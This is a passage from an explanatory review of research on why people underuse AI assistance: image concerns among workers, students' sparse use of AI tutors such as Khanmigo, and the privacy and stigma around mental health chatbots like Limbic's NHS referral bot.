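λ corresponds to r, the expected harm to reputation, in the earlier decision rule. In private, λ is 0, so a worker should accept the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85 percent sure of their own. If they expect the specialist to score people as the 93 workers did, λ is 0.36, and they should switch only when they are less than 49 percent sure. Someone who is 60 percent sure would then keep their own answer, even though it is 25 percentage points less likely to be right than the AI's.

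Sorting photos is different from using a chat assistant. The workers in Almog's study committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, and the software counted every time they changed it. The consultant decides what to ask ChatGPT, rewrites some of its answers and throws others away, so no single number measures how much she relied on it. Her manager might know less about her AI use, but might also assume she used it more than she did.

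The result is also hard to apply to AI in general because the specialist saw how often workers changed their minds, and frequent changes may make someone look unsure regardless of where the advice came from. Almog had no comparison group that received the same recommendations from a person, so some of the effect could come from a reluctance to look indecisive that has little to do with AI. However, Almog argues that the effect may be larger in ordinary jobs, where employees rarely know exactly what their evaluators want.

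### Other explanations for underuse

Image concern explains only part of the underuse in Almog's experiment. The workers' first answers were right about 55 percent of the time and the AI's 85 percent, so anyone who accepted every recommendation could expect to score about 85 percent. The private group scored 79.1 percent, almost 6 percentage points less, even though nobody would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Visibility lowered scores by another 2.7 points, about a third of the visible groups' total shortfall.

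Algorithm aversion is one possible reason that even the private group rejected so much good advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey traced this aversion to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Almog tried to limit it by warning workers that the AI sometimes missed pictures that looked easy to humans. Because Almog assigned workers to the private and visible groups at random, any remaining aversion should have been about equal in both, so it can't explain the difference between them.

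Overconfidence could produce the same behavior. A worker who feels 90 percent sure but is right only 60 percent of the time will keep wrong answers because they believe them. According to Almog, researchers have mostly blamed overconfidence and related errors for the underuse of AI recommendations in hiring, radiology and pretrial release decisions. If that is the cause, people need feedback on their own accuracy, and hiding their AI use from their boss won't help.

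Employees also need to know how to use the tools and whether they may. CIO Dive reports that KJ Kusch of WalkMe, which sells software to help employees adopt other software, said people lower down in companies struggle with how to use AI. In *Using AI at work*, Sandle (2026) reports that six in ten survey respondents said their employer had no AI guidelines or weren't sure whether it had any. An observer can't tell whether a consultant is holding back because she is unsure of the rules or because she is embarrassed.

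Some employees want to do the work themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, said workers who resist AI "have pride in what they do" and will always look for the tool's flaws. That sounds closer to self-threat than to image concern, but Adika sells software adoption and is likely to see resistance as a matter of attitude, when the flaws may be real.

These causes are hard to separate by asking people, because a worker who fears looking lazy may say instead that the tool is unreliable, and may even believe it. Random assignment avoids this problem, so Almog's experiment is better evidence of image concern than any survey of why people don't use AI.

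### Showing off AI use

By late 2026, many American employees were under pressure to look as if they used AI more than they did. In a survey of 1,000 full-time US employees made with Visier, a business analytics company, 48 percent admitted exaggerating how much or how well they used AI to meet their bosses' expectations, according to PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*. *Navigating AI in the Workplace*, by SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, reports that 45 percent of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use AI. Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2026) reports that bosses now treat AI use as something to appraise.

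Yet many workers hide their use of AI. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Euronews, 2026) describes a survey by Use.AI, an AI company, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it. In the same survey, 30 percent said they had accepted praise for work that AI had largely produced, and 19 percent said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young employees who are trying to keep their jobs are also hiding their AI use.

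Several of these surveys come from companies that sell products to employers worried about how their staff use AI, so the companies benefit from alarming results. The results also don't agree very well. In August, *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported WalkMe's finding that employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise. Less than two months later, the Visier survey found that nearly half of employees were exaggerating. The questions probably differed, and people don't always admit to dishonesty in surveys, so the percentages are rough. Still, it seems clear that some employees hide their AI use and others inflate it.

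The same person can advertise that she uses AI and hide it in specific pieces of work. A consultant might tell her manager that AI has transformed her work, because she wants to seem up to date, and then present every set of slides as entirely her own. Claiming to be good with AI adds to her reputation, while admitting that AI made the slides takes away some of the credit for them.

### When AI use improves a person's image

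Whether AI use helps or harms someone's image depends on who is judging. In a spring 2026 experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American knowledge workers evaluated the same email summarizing a business proposal. When a note disclosed that a colleague had used AI to write it, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that colleague for a prominent project.

The reason the colleague gave for using AI made some difference. When the colleague wrote that AI had saved time, 43 percent of participants would recommend them, compared with 51 percent when the stated reason was that AI had helped to support the team and the client. Both did worse than a colleague who didn't mention AI. But among participants who said their own workplace celebrated AI use, the impression of laziness almost disappeared, and they rated the AI user as more efficient. Atlassian couldn't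 randomly assign people to workplaces, so this may partly reflect who works in such places. It fits Reif and colleagues' finding that people who often use AI are kinder to others who do.

In Almog's model, rewarding workers for switching to the AI's answer creates a different problem, because λ becomes negative and they switch too often. If λ is −0.1 and the AI is right 85 percent of the time, workers switch whenever they are less than 95 percent sure of their own answer, so someone who is 90 percent sure of a correct answer gives it up. Accuracy is highest when λ is 0, meaning that AI use itself does not affect anyone's score.

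Some employees may already be using AI for show. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who feel they must use AI even when it slows them down, and who lie about how much it has helped. An employer that counts AI use in appraisals will see uptake rise, but some of the new use will be for show, and the employer won't be able to tell which from the usage log.

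Employees can also face opposite pressures in the same office. Managers may reward AI use in appraisals, while the colleagues who choose partners for the next project think less of anyone who admits to it. An employee in that position is safest praising AI to her manager and keeping quiet about it with everyone else.

### Asking colleagues for help

People who worry about what their colleagues think of them may avoid AI when others can see them use it, but may turn to it when the alternative is asking a colleague.

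In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (November 2026), Chow, Deng and colleagues asked 248 American knowledge workers to each imagine up to ten situations at work, some with AI and some without. The participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback on the task, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 0.24 points lower when they imagined using AI.

The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was 0.26 points for checking a draft. For looking up information and seeking reassurance about one's own view, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It made no clear difference whether people used AI for support or let it do the whole task. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from coworkers, and others said they needed less help. Much of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with image, since it is reasonable not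 to bother a colleague if the AI's answer is good enough.

Concern about image seems to matter more in Chow and colleagues' other main result. Participants were about 0.3 points more willing to ask for help when they imagined using AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could read the conversation, than when they imagined using it privately. Some said the conversation would prove they had already tried to solve the problem, or that they would no longer have to reveal their AI use because everyone knew about it.

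This seems to conflict with Almog's finding that people use AI less when others can see it. But Almog's specialist saw only a count of switches, whereas a colleague in a shared workspace can read the questions, the corrections and the rejected drafts. The colleague can more easily tell what the person contributed, and so has less reason to assume laziness. Colleagues who might help are also less threatening than someone who decides on the next contract. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

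The effects in Chow and colleagues' study are modest and concern what people said they would do. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it, so the sample probably included few people who feel ashamed of using AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* describes a further risk in competitive workplaces, where coworkers give less help to AI users they see as dependent on it. Someone who asks colleagues for help less often because she has AI may then find them less willing to help when she does ask.

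A shared workspace also has drawbacks. A colleague who joins late may have to read a long exchange with an AI to work out the question, which the person asking for help would otherwise have explained. Chow and colleagues also told participants to imagine that they were already using AI in the shared workspace, but some of them might have stopped if their manager could read the exchange too.

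## Why students leave AI tutors unused

In some ways, uptake is simpler to study in schools than in offices. Thirteen-year-olds in a remedial math class aren't competing for contracts, the school has already paid for the AI tutor, and the timetable includes time to use it. Most students still leave the tutor unused most of the time, even right after getting something wrong.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

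In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. Students below grade level had daily remedial math sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy, practicing exercises matched to their latest test scores, with the AI tutor Khanmigo available beside every exercise. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, a mix of teacher-led practice and math software without an AI tutor.

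Khan Academy set up Khanmigo to coach students with hints and questions rather than give them answers. Students could click an icon to open a chat and type whatever they liked, or click a ready-made request such as "Help me check my answer."

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Nearly all of the students (96 percent) wrote to the tutor at least once, but the median student did so on only about one practice day in three. The median student wrote in 17 percent of sessions with a mistake, compared with 14 percent of all sessions, so making a mistake hardly changed whether a student asked for help.

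Some students used the tutor far more than others. The most active tenth messaged it in at least half of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and the least active tenth in fewer than 4 percent. When students messaged the tutor in such a session, they sent a median of three messages and an average of six or seven.

Most of what they wrote contained little mathematics, as the table shows. The examples are the researchers' close paraphrases.

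| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low-effort reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The students sent about 94,000 messages during exercises, so the 14.5 percent is roughly one question or step of reasoning for every seven sessions. The bare answers are harder to interpret because Khanmigo asks questions that prompt such replies. A student who types "6 x 8" may be thinking hard about the area of a rectangle or may just want to end the chat.

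Whether uptake looks high or low depends on the measure. Only around 15 percent of people with access to Khanmigo engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. In the compulsory sessions in Tennessee, nearly all students used the tutor, but they used it in only a small share of the moments when they needed help.

### Why the tutor can't take credit for the gains

The program did help students learn. Math scores in grades that used it rose by about 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than they would have otherwise, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate for the second year alone was 0.08 standard deviations, and Oreopoulos and Low calculate that a student who took part for all of that year gained about 0.14. Intensive human tutoring typically adds 0.2 to 0.4, but it costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the Khan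 Academy license cost about $15. The evidence for the gain is decent but not overwhelming, since one of the stricter statistical checks gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The random assignment can't isolate Khanmigo's effect, because students in the chosen grades also got a different set of exercises, matched to their level, and about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of this practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found a gain of about 0.005 per hour on average, and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that practiced most efficiently, so practice alone could account for the whole gain.

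Within the program, students who mastered more skills improved more. Once the researchers took mastered skills into account, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This comparison is weaker, because struggling students may both chat more and improve less. A good conversation with Khanmigo might still teach a student a lot, but these students had too few good conversations to tell.

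### Opening the chat automatically

For the first year and a half, students had to click to open the Khanmigo chat. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made it open by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of sessions with a message, the share with both a mistake and a message, or the number of messages students sent once they had started.

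This result appears only in a footnote, but it may be the most useful one in the paper for anyone designing an assistant. The switch reached everyone at once, between two terms, so the only comparison is before and after, and it could have missed a small effect. But a large one would probably have shown up in this many sessions.

Defaults can be very powerful in other settings. When an employer enrolls workers in a pension plan unless they object, most stay in it, so they get a pension without doing anything. An open chat window doesn't help a student who does nothing, because she still has to write something and then deal with the reply.

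### An AI reading tutor with human encouragement

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a push from a person would get younger children to use an AI reading platform. In one school district, 174 children in grades one to five were supposed to use it in an after-school program. In another, 181 children in grades one to three were supposed to use it during the school day. The children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the company behind the platform said children usually begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

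The researchers randomly assigned some of the children to work in small groups with a human tutor. The tutors were program staff in the first district and middle school students in the second. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading. A check-in at the start and a reflection at the end took up to half of each session.

Among the children without a human tutor, 39 percent in the first district and 47 percent in the second never used the platform. Average use, including those who never logged on, was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Human tutors added one minute in the first district, which was only marginally significant, and a little over four in the second. Children with tutors also read 71 percent more stories in the first district and 80 percent more in the second, but those without tutors read so few that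 the increase in the first district was one extra story every five weeks. Reading scores didn't improve in either district.

The tutors made no clear difference to whether a child ever logged on. In the weeks when children without a tutor used the platform, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 minutes, close to the recommended amount, in the other. But they used it in only four or five weeks of a program that lasted between 14 and 31. The main problem was therefore getting started, and much of that may have been outside the children's control. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that Robinson and colleagues don't know why so many stayed away, and that teachers may have told them to do something else. Children who didn't log on for that reason weren't declining help.

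Children who used the platform tended to be better readers already, and fewer of them received special education, so the children who might have gained most from extra practice got the least.

### Help avoidance in older tutoring software

Researchers saw the same behavior long before chatbots. In the 2000s, Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied high school students learning geometry with a program called the Cognitive Tutor. Students could ask it for a hint at any step. The first hint was general, later ones were more specific, and the last one almost gave the answer.

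Many students used these hints badly. Some made repeated errors on a step without asking for a hint, which is help avoidance. Others clicked quickly through the hints to the last one and copied the answer, which the researchers called help abuse. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) cites a similar finding that beginning programmers either avoid help when they need it or use it to skip the learning.

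Aleven's group then extended the program to comment on how students used hints, for example by suggesting that they slow down and read one. Students used hints better, but they didn't clearly learn more geometry.

This history makes it unlikely that students use Khanmigo so little mainly because it is AI. The geometry program couldn't hold a conversation or make up facts, and nobody considered using it cheating. The students in Tennessee also showed both of the old habits. They sent no message after most mistakes, and some of those who did write just asked for the answer.

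### Possible explanations

Oreopoulos and Low's records show what the students typed but not why they typed so little. Several explanations are possible, but the data count against the simplest versions of some.

Opening the chat automatically did not help, perhaps because the conversation itself also takes effort. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) measured this effort in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in the same district. They built a math practice platform called NUMI and gave a random half of the students an AI tutor that walked them through their mistakes, while the other half saw a worked solution. Among students who could move on whenever they liked, those with the tutor spent about 1.6 minutes longer on the first exercise and finished about one fewer question.

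Students with the tutor were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. A week later, they also did about three percentage points better on the kind of question they had practiced first, but only if NUMI had made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and that result was only marginally significant. So the help takes time and thought immediately, while the benefit comes later and is small and uncertain. Oreopoulos and Low mention present bias, the tendency to give immediate drawbacks too much weight. One student in their study asked Khanmigo to just give the answer, because it was already wrong and there was no point in doing it again. That request is logical if the student only wants to get through the session.

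Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasizes a different obstacle in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. The first version of Khanmigo, he writes, required students to notice that they needed help and to know how to ask for it. The Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* quotes him comparing this to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to come to him. "Some will; most won't," he said.

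The difficulty of asking a good question about something you don't understand is a plausible explanation, but at most a partial one. The software told students when an answer was wrong and offered ready-made requests, so they didn't have to phrase their own. They clicked on these requests fairly often, but the median student still sent nothing in more than 80 percent of the sessions with a mistake.

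Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo around this diagnosis. Khanmigo now offers help while students work, gives different support before and after they attempt a problem, and asks them to explain how they reached an answer. Students can still ignore it. Khan Academy tried the changes in selected districts, then planned to bring them to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026, and says that some work well and others need improvement. The Tennessee results predate the redesign, so we can't use them to judge whether it works. Students' silence after the chat began to open by itself suggests that making the tutor more visible won't be enough, but a specific question about a student's own answer is easier to respond to than an empty text box.

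NUMI's tutor goes further. It starts after a mistake without waiting for a question, and one of its hints asks students to choose between two possible first steps. But Oreopoulos and colleagues compared it with no AI tutor rather than with an otherwise identical one that waits for students to ask, so they can't say how much starting unprompted increased use. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *NUMI* entry, a follow-up trial in grades four to nine will test which features get students to engage productively and will run through the 2026–27 school year.

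Students may also have been annoyed that Khanmigo wouldn't give them answers. Khan Academy's developers had noticed that students seemed to fish for answers more when Khanmigo was made stricter. In an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with a restricted AI tutor learned no more than students without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that those students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't do the problems for them.

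In Tennessee, the students who remained in the remedial program in the second year practiced for 42 minutes a week in the fall and 48 in the spring. They continued to have about 2.6 chats a week, so chats per minute of practice fell by about an eighth. The students may have been gradually giving up on the tutor, but they could also have been getting better at math, or the novelty could have worn off.

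Routine is a good explanation for why students practiced more than they chatted. They practiced because the session was for practice, with an adult in the room and an exercise on the screen. Chatting with Khanmigo wasn't part of the routine in the same way, since a student could do everything the session required without sending a message. Robinson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Human tutors had little or no effect at several sites and a meaningful one at others, which suggests that local arrangements mattered.

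The students could also have got help elsewhere. A teacher or specialist led each group of four to eight, and the message records would not show whether a student asked her, asked a friend or went back to a Khan Academy video. Some students who appeared to avoid help may therefore have got it from a better source.

### Does low use show shame?

Shame could also explain the low use. Students were in these sessions because they had fallen behind, and talking about a mistake might feel like more proof of that. But low use alone doesn't show that students felt ashamed, because boredom, a helpful teacher or a low opinion of the tutor could also cause it.

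A few details count against shame as the main cause. Everyone in the group had the same tutor, so using it didn't single anyone out, and almost everyone tried it. Students also felt free to ask Khanmigo for jokes, raps and an essay on the history of pizza. But this doesn't rule shame out, since students may well joke with a program to avoid admitting they're lost. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how embarrassed students feel, or randomly vary who can see their chats.

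The clearest accounts of shame come from older students. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 undergraduates in computing courses at four American universities in the second half of 2025. The interviewers were also undergraduates, because the researchers expected students to be less open with faculty. They asked about shame indirectly, for example by asking what had happened when someone saw the student using AI.

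Many of the students hid their AI use. One switched tabs when his professor walked behind him, and another said she would turn her screen brightness down. Another student felt "caught red-handed" when the student next to them noticed. Students also judged each other. One, who closes ChatGPT as quickly as she can, said she judges classmates who use it in class and won't use it in front of strangers for the same reason. In one course, students shamed their teacher for using AI to come up with ideas.

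Some students considered using AI cheating even where their professors allowed it, and one said using it felt bad even when he only wanted an example problem. Another enjoyed programming but felt like a fraud when using AI for it. These feelings are closer to self-threat than to image concern.

Yet these students kept using AI. Several described feeling ashamed, deciding to stop, and returning to it at the next deadline. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame and guilt affected whether students hid their AI use more than whether they used it. The consultant with ChatGPT on her own phone fits the same pattern. But all 19 students were regular users, so the interviews couldn't have found anyone whom shame had kept away from AI altogether. The interviews were also about general chatbots that can do the whole assignment, and a student may feel very differently about a tutor that the school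 has chosen and that won't give answers.

### A private tutor for students who fear asking

Shame can also push students toward AI when the alternative is to ask a person. Hamilton and colleagues interviewed a student who hesitated to go to her professor's office hours because he had seen her in class and, she felt, knew she was struggling, so she used AI instead.

In a survey of database students by Luik and colleagues, those who felt threatened by asking for help used AI more. Students who tended to avoid help in general used AI no more or less than others, once the researchers accounted for how threatening they found it to ask. AI may therefore attract students who want help but dread asking a person for it, and do little for those who avoid all help. These results come from one course and only about 137 students, because this part of the analysis left some out. Students in online practical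 groups also used AI for a wider range of activities, perhaps because they had nobody nearby to ask.

Gray and Hobbs built a tutor called Beacon for students who avoid asking for help. It uses the teaching materials from a university's programming courses to answer questions, and it explains ideas without writing the solution. The researchers gave 15 computing students a £10 voucher each to try it on six set tasks. In a questionnaire beforehand, more than 60 percent said they sometimes avoided asking for help when they needed it, and three quarters said they felt anxious when they didn't understand a topic.

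Afterwards, 13 of the 15 students agreed that Beacon made it easier to seek help privately, and eight agreed that it reduced their anxiety when they were unsure. Fourteen thought it could be particularly good for students with low confidence, but only seven said they would use it again for their course, and five were neutral. It's easier to recommend a tool for someone else than to adopt it yourself, and some students also found Beacon slow and its answers too long.

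The students had to use Beacon to complete the tasks, so the study measures what they thought of it, not whether they would choose to use it. Beacon's designers also ran the evaluation. A better test would give Beacon to a randomly chosen half of the students in a course and count how often anxious students in each half ask anyone for help, including the lecturer. Gray and Hobbs hope that Beacon can be a first step toward talking to staff, but it could just as easily replace those conversations, as AI seems to have done for the student who avoided office hours.

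### When more use isn't better

Schools presumably want students to use AI tutors so that they learn more, but use doesn't guarantee learning. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 math classrooms. Teachers in half of the classrooms were to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, for a total of 12 hours. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classrooms.

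Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain looks very large in years because, by this conversion, a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Google was also testing its own product. Even so, the effect is about three times the second-year gain in Tennessee, and the program was much shorter.

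About 69 percent of the Sierra Leone students engaged with Guided Learning, while 96 percent of the Tennessee students messaged Khanmigo at least once. The two trials may count engagement differently, and the schools differ in almost every way. But ranking the programs by the share of students who ever used the tutor would put them in the wrong order. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, and Google reports that students used it to build understanding in over 90 percent of conversations. In Tennessee, the tutor was separate from the lesson, and students mostly worked without it.

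Heavy use can even do harm if students let the AI do the work they would have learned from. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam taken without it. Students with the restricted tutor avoided that harm. Unrestricted GPT-4 would have looked like a success during practice by any measure of uptake.

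The Tennessee students underused Khanmigo only if talking to it would have helped them, and nobody has yet shown that a few more messages would have taught them more math. A student who ignored the chat after a mistake but got the next problem right may not have missed anything. Another who made the same mistake all year without asking anyone probably did, but a message count wouldn't distinguish between them.

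## Privacy, stigma and AI help in health

The student who avoided office hours found it easier to ask AI than her professor. The same preference may be common in health, because people can be ashamed of a condition or of telling anyone about it. An employee who uses AI risks looking lazy, but someone with depression or a sexually transmitted infection may feel that talking to a person is riskier than talking to a program.

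Suppose the consultant starts having panic attacks before client meetings. Under the decision rule, again with invented numbers, therapy has an expected benefit of 16. Finding a therapist takes effort (e = 5), asking for help hurts her pride (s = 4) and she fears that her employer will find out (r = 8). These add up to 17, which is more than the benefit, so she doesn't go. A chatbot has an expected benefit of only 8, but if e = 1, s = 3 and r = 0, the total is 4, and she will use it because it is so much easier to ask for.

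Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Participants described using it when they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. The researchers surveyed only people who had used AI in a crisis, so we don't know how many people in crisis called a friend or a hotline instead, or contacted nobody. The accounts also don't show whether a private program brings more people into treatment, a question on which the best field evidence comes from England.

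### A referral chatbot in the NHS

NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's program for anxiety and depression, lets patients refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. They usually do so by phone or online form. Limbic, a London company, makes a chatbot that collects the same information as the form on a service's website, adds questionnaires about symptoms and sends everything to the clinical team.

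Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept their online forms. They counted referrals in the three months before and after each launch, about 129,400 patients in all. The table gives the changes from the final version of the study, published in 2024, as reported in The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*

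| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Control services |
|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* reports that the rise was 29 percent for ethnic minority patients as a whole.

The 15 percent figure looks like an error, and the true figure is probably higher. The Mental Elf reports that referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 (17.5 percent) in the chatbot services and from 30,425 to 32,240 (6 percent) in the others. The error may have come from dividing the first increase by the later count instead of the earlier one, which gives 14.9 percent. By these counts, the chatbot services received about 3,500 more referrals than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as the others, or roughly 250 more per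 service over three months.

The 179 percent rise in non-binary patients is much less impressive than it looks because there were so few to begin with. The 2023 version of the study put the rise at 235 percent, and the width of its confidence interval implies about 100 non-binary patients before the launches and 335 afterwards across all 14 services, or about 17 more per service. Some of these patients might have come anyway without being recorded as non-binary, if the chatbot asked about gender more consistently than the old forms did. The same calculation gives thousands of ethnic minority patients, so their increase is more reliable.

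Habicht and colleagues didn't decide which services got the chatbot, so the services that bought it may also have been advertising more or hiring staff, and either could bring in referrals. The researchers reply that none of the services adopted it as part of a wider digital program and that referrals rose right after each launch. The launches were also spread over time, so a seasonal peak is an unlikely explanation.

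Five of the six researchers worked for Limbic and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant. The team used official referral statistics, which Limbic doesn't control, but chose the comparison services and the time periods. An independent trial that randomly assigned which services got the chatbot would be much more convincing.

Other evidence is mixed. NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals* reports a 30 percent rise in referrals at a service in Surrey after it introduced the chatbot, but gives no comparison group. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, some patients interviewed in North West England found self-referral easier than going through their family doctor because it felt anonymous. This finding supports private self-referral in general but has little to do with AI.

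In South London, however, many ethnic minority groups were less likely than White British patients to refer themselves, according to *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* (IAPT is the program's former name). The same paper cites interviews with low-income patients who had worked up the courage to tell their doctor about their mental health and could feel dismissed when told to refer themselves. A chatbot on the service's website might make the self-referral form easier for these patients, but only if they still want to visit the website.

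### Why referrals may have risen

Patients could leave a comment after completing their referral, and Habicht and colleagues used a language model to sort 42,332 of these comments by theme. Convenience was the advantage patients mentioned most often. Bisexual patients and those from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, which fits the idea that some people chose the chatbot to avoid being judged. Asian and Black patients more often mentioned realizing that they needed treatment.

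The comments averaged 51 characters, and the model sorted them with only moderate accuracy. They also came only from people who had finished the referral, so they leave out anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to close it.

Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, makes the more basic objection that the online forms in the control services didn't involve a human either, so the absence of a human can't by itself explain why the chatbot did better. Sin suggests that the chatbot seemed to be "alongside" people as they answered a long list of difficult questions, and that many would have given up without its encouragement. If so, the chatbot worked partly because it was a bit like a person.

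It may also have worked because it opened automatically, so nobody had to search for the form. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat open automatically, students didn't use it more. But opening automatically probably helps more when people already want what is offered. Visitors to a therapy service's website have usually come to look for help, while the students were there because it was on their timetable.

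We also don't know how much the extra referrals helped. Waiting times didn't get noticeably longer, and the share of patients who received a clinical assessment didn't fall. But Sin points out that the study doesn't follow the additional patients into treatment, where they would have to talk to a human therapist. Some may have dropped out at that point. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that, in several settings, the most common number of therapy sessions a person attends is one.

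### Are people who fear stigma more likely to use a chatbot?

If privacy attracts people to chatbots, those who most fear being labeled mentally ill should be especially willing to use one. Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 329 American adults from an online job marketplace (*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, 2024). After a survey, they offered participants a session with Tabatha, a chatbot that screens users for depression and suggests suitable resources. Participants got the same pay whether or not they accepted.

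About two thirds accepted, including 73 of the 83 who said they were currently in distress. In this group, the only significant predictor of accepting was label avoidance, which means avoiding mental health services to escape the label of mental illness. Each additional point on the label avoidance scale raised the odds of accepting by about 14 percent (margin of error 1 to 29 percent).

This is weak evidence, because only ten distressed people declined, and the result could have disappeared if a few people had decided differently. The scale also measures self-stigma about seeking help, which seems closer to self-threat than to a fear of what others will say. Participants couldn't choose to see a therapist instead, so the survey doesn't show that people who avoid labels prefer a chatbot to a person. They might have been more interested in the subject.

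The other results don't suggest that Tabatha mainly reached people who had avoided care. Among those already receiving mental health treatment, 82 percent accepted, compared with 61 percent of those who weren't. People with health insurance were also more likely to accept.

Hannah, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *As Effective as You Perceive It*, surveyed 73 people, mostly psychology students at an Australian university, who had used ChatGPT for their own mental health difficulties. Those who had used it more didn't report significantly more or less stigma. But people who thought it had helped them more expected less judgment from others if they were to have a mental disorder.

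In the researchers' mediation analysis, ChatGPT use was linked to anticipated stigma in two opposing ways that nearly cancelled out. Frequent users tended to find ChatGPT more helpful, and finding it helpful went with less anticipated stigma (an indirect effect of −0.24 in standardized units). But among people who found it equally helpful, those who used it more anticipated more stigma (0.31). Fear of being judged may lead people to use ChatGPT, and a good experience may then reduce that fear.

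Other explanations fit the data equally well. Someone who expects kindness from people may also rate ChatGPT's advice more generously. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show which came first, and the mediation analysis doesn't solve this. Hannah and colleagues also excluded the 324 people from the original sample who had never used ChatGPT for this purpose, so they couldn't compare users with non-users. To find out whether fear of stigma leads people to AI, researchers could randomly offer participants either a chatbot or a person, and check whether this affects the responses of those who fear stigma most more than it affects others.

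### Private from people, but not from records

A chatbot offers some privacy because nobody sees your face when you describe your symptoms. But it may be much less private in another way, because it produces a written record that somebody else keeps. Limbic's chatbot attaches patients' answers to their electronic health records, so patients avoid the conversation but still disclose the information.

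Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, asked 1,287 people in the UK, most of them from ethnic minorities, how comfortable they would be sharing different kinds of information with a sexual health chatbot. On a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more discomfort, the average was 1.7 for demographic details, 2.3 for sensitive health information and 2.6 for personally identifying information. People were generally fairly comfortable sharing all three, but less so with identifying information than with health information. One interviewee worried about having "all these things linked to me" through an email address.

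The people who talked to Tabatha had the same worry. Only 63 of the 222 who accepted the session gave a phone number so that the chatbot could check on them two weeks later. Of those who refused, 61 said their contact information was private, 34 said they didn't give their number to strangers, and 20 didn't want to give it to a robot. Only three said they didn't trust chatbots. Most of these people had just answered questions about depression, so they were protecting their anonymity rather than hiding their symptoms.

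Designers can't always offer both anonymity and follow-up. If a patient tells Limbic's chatbot that she is suicidal, it directs her to emergency services and sends a crisis alert to the therapy service, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*. Many people would want that, but someone who fears losing control over what happens next may say less. Truthfully explaining who will see an answer could therefore make some people more willing to talk and others less willing.

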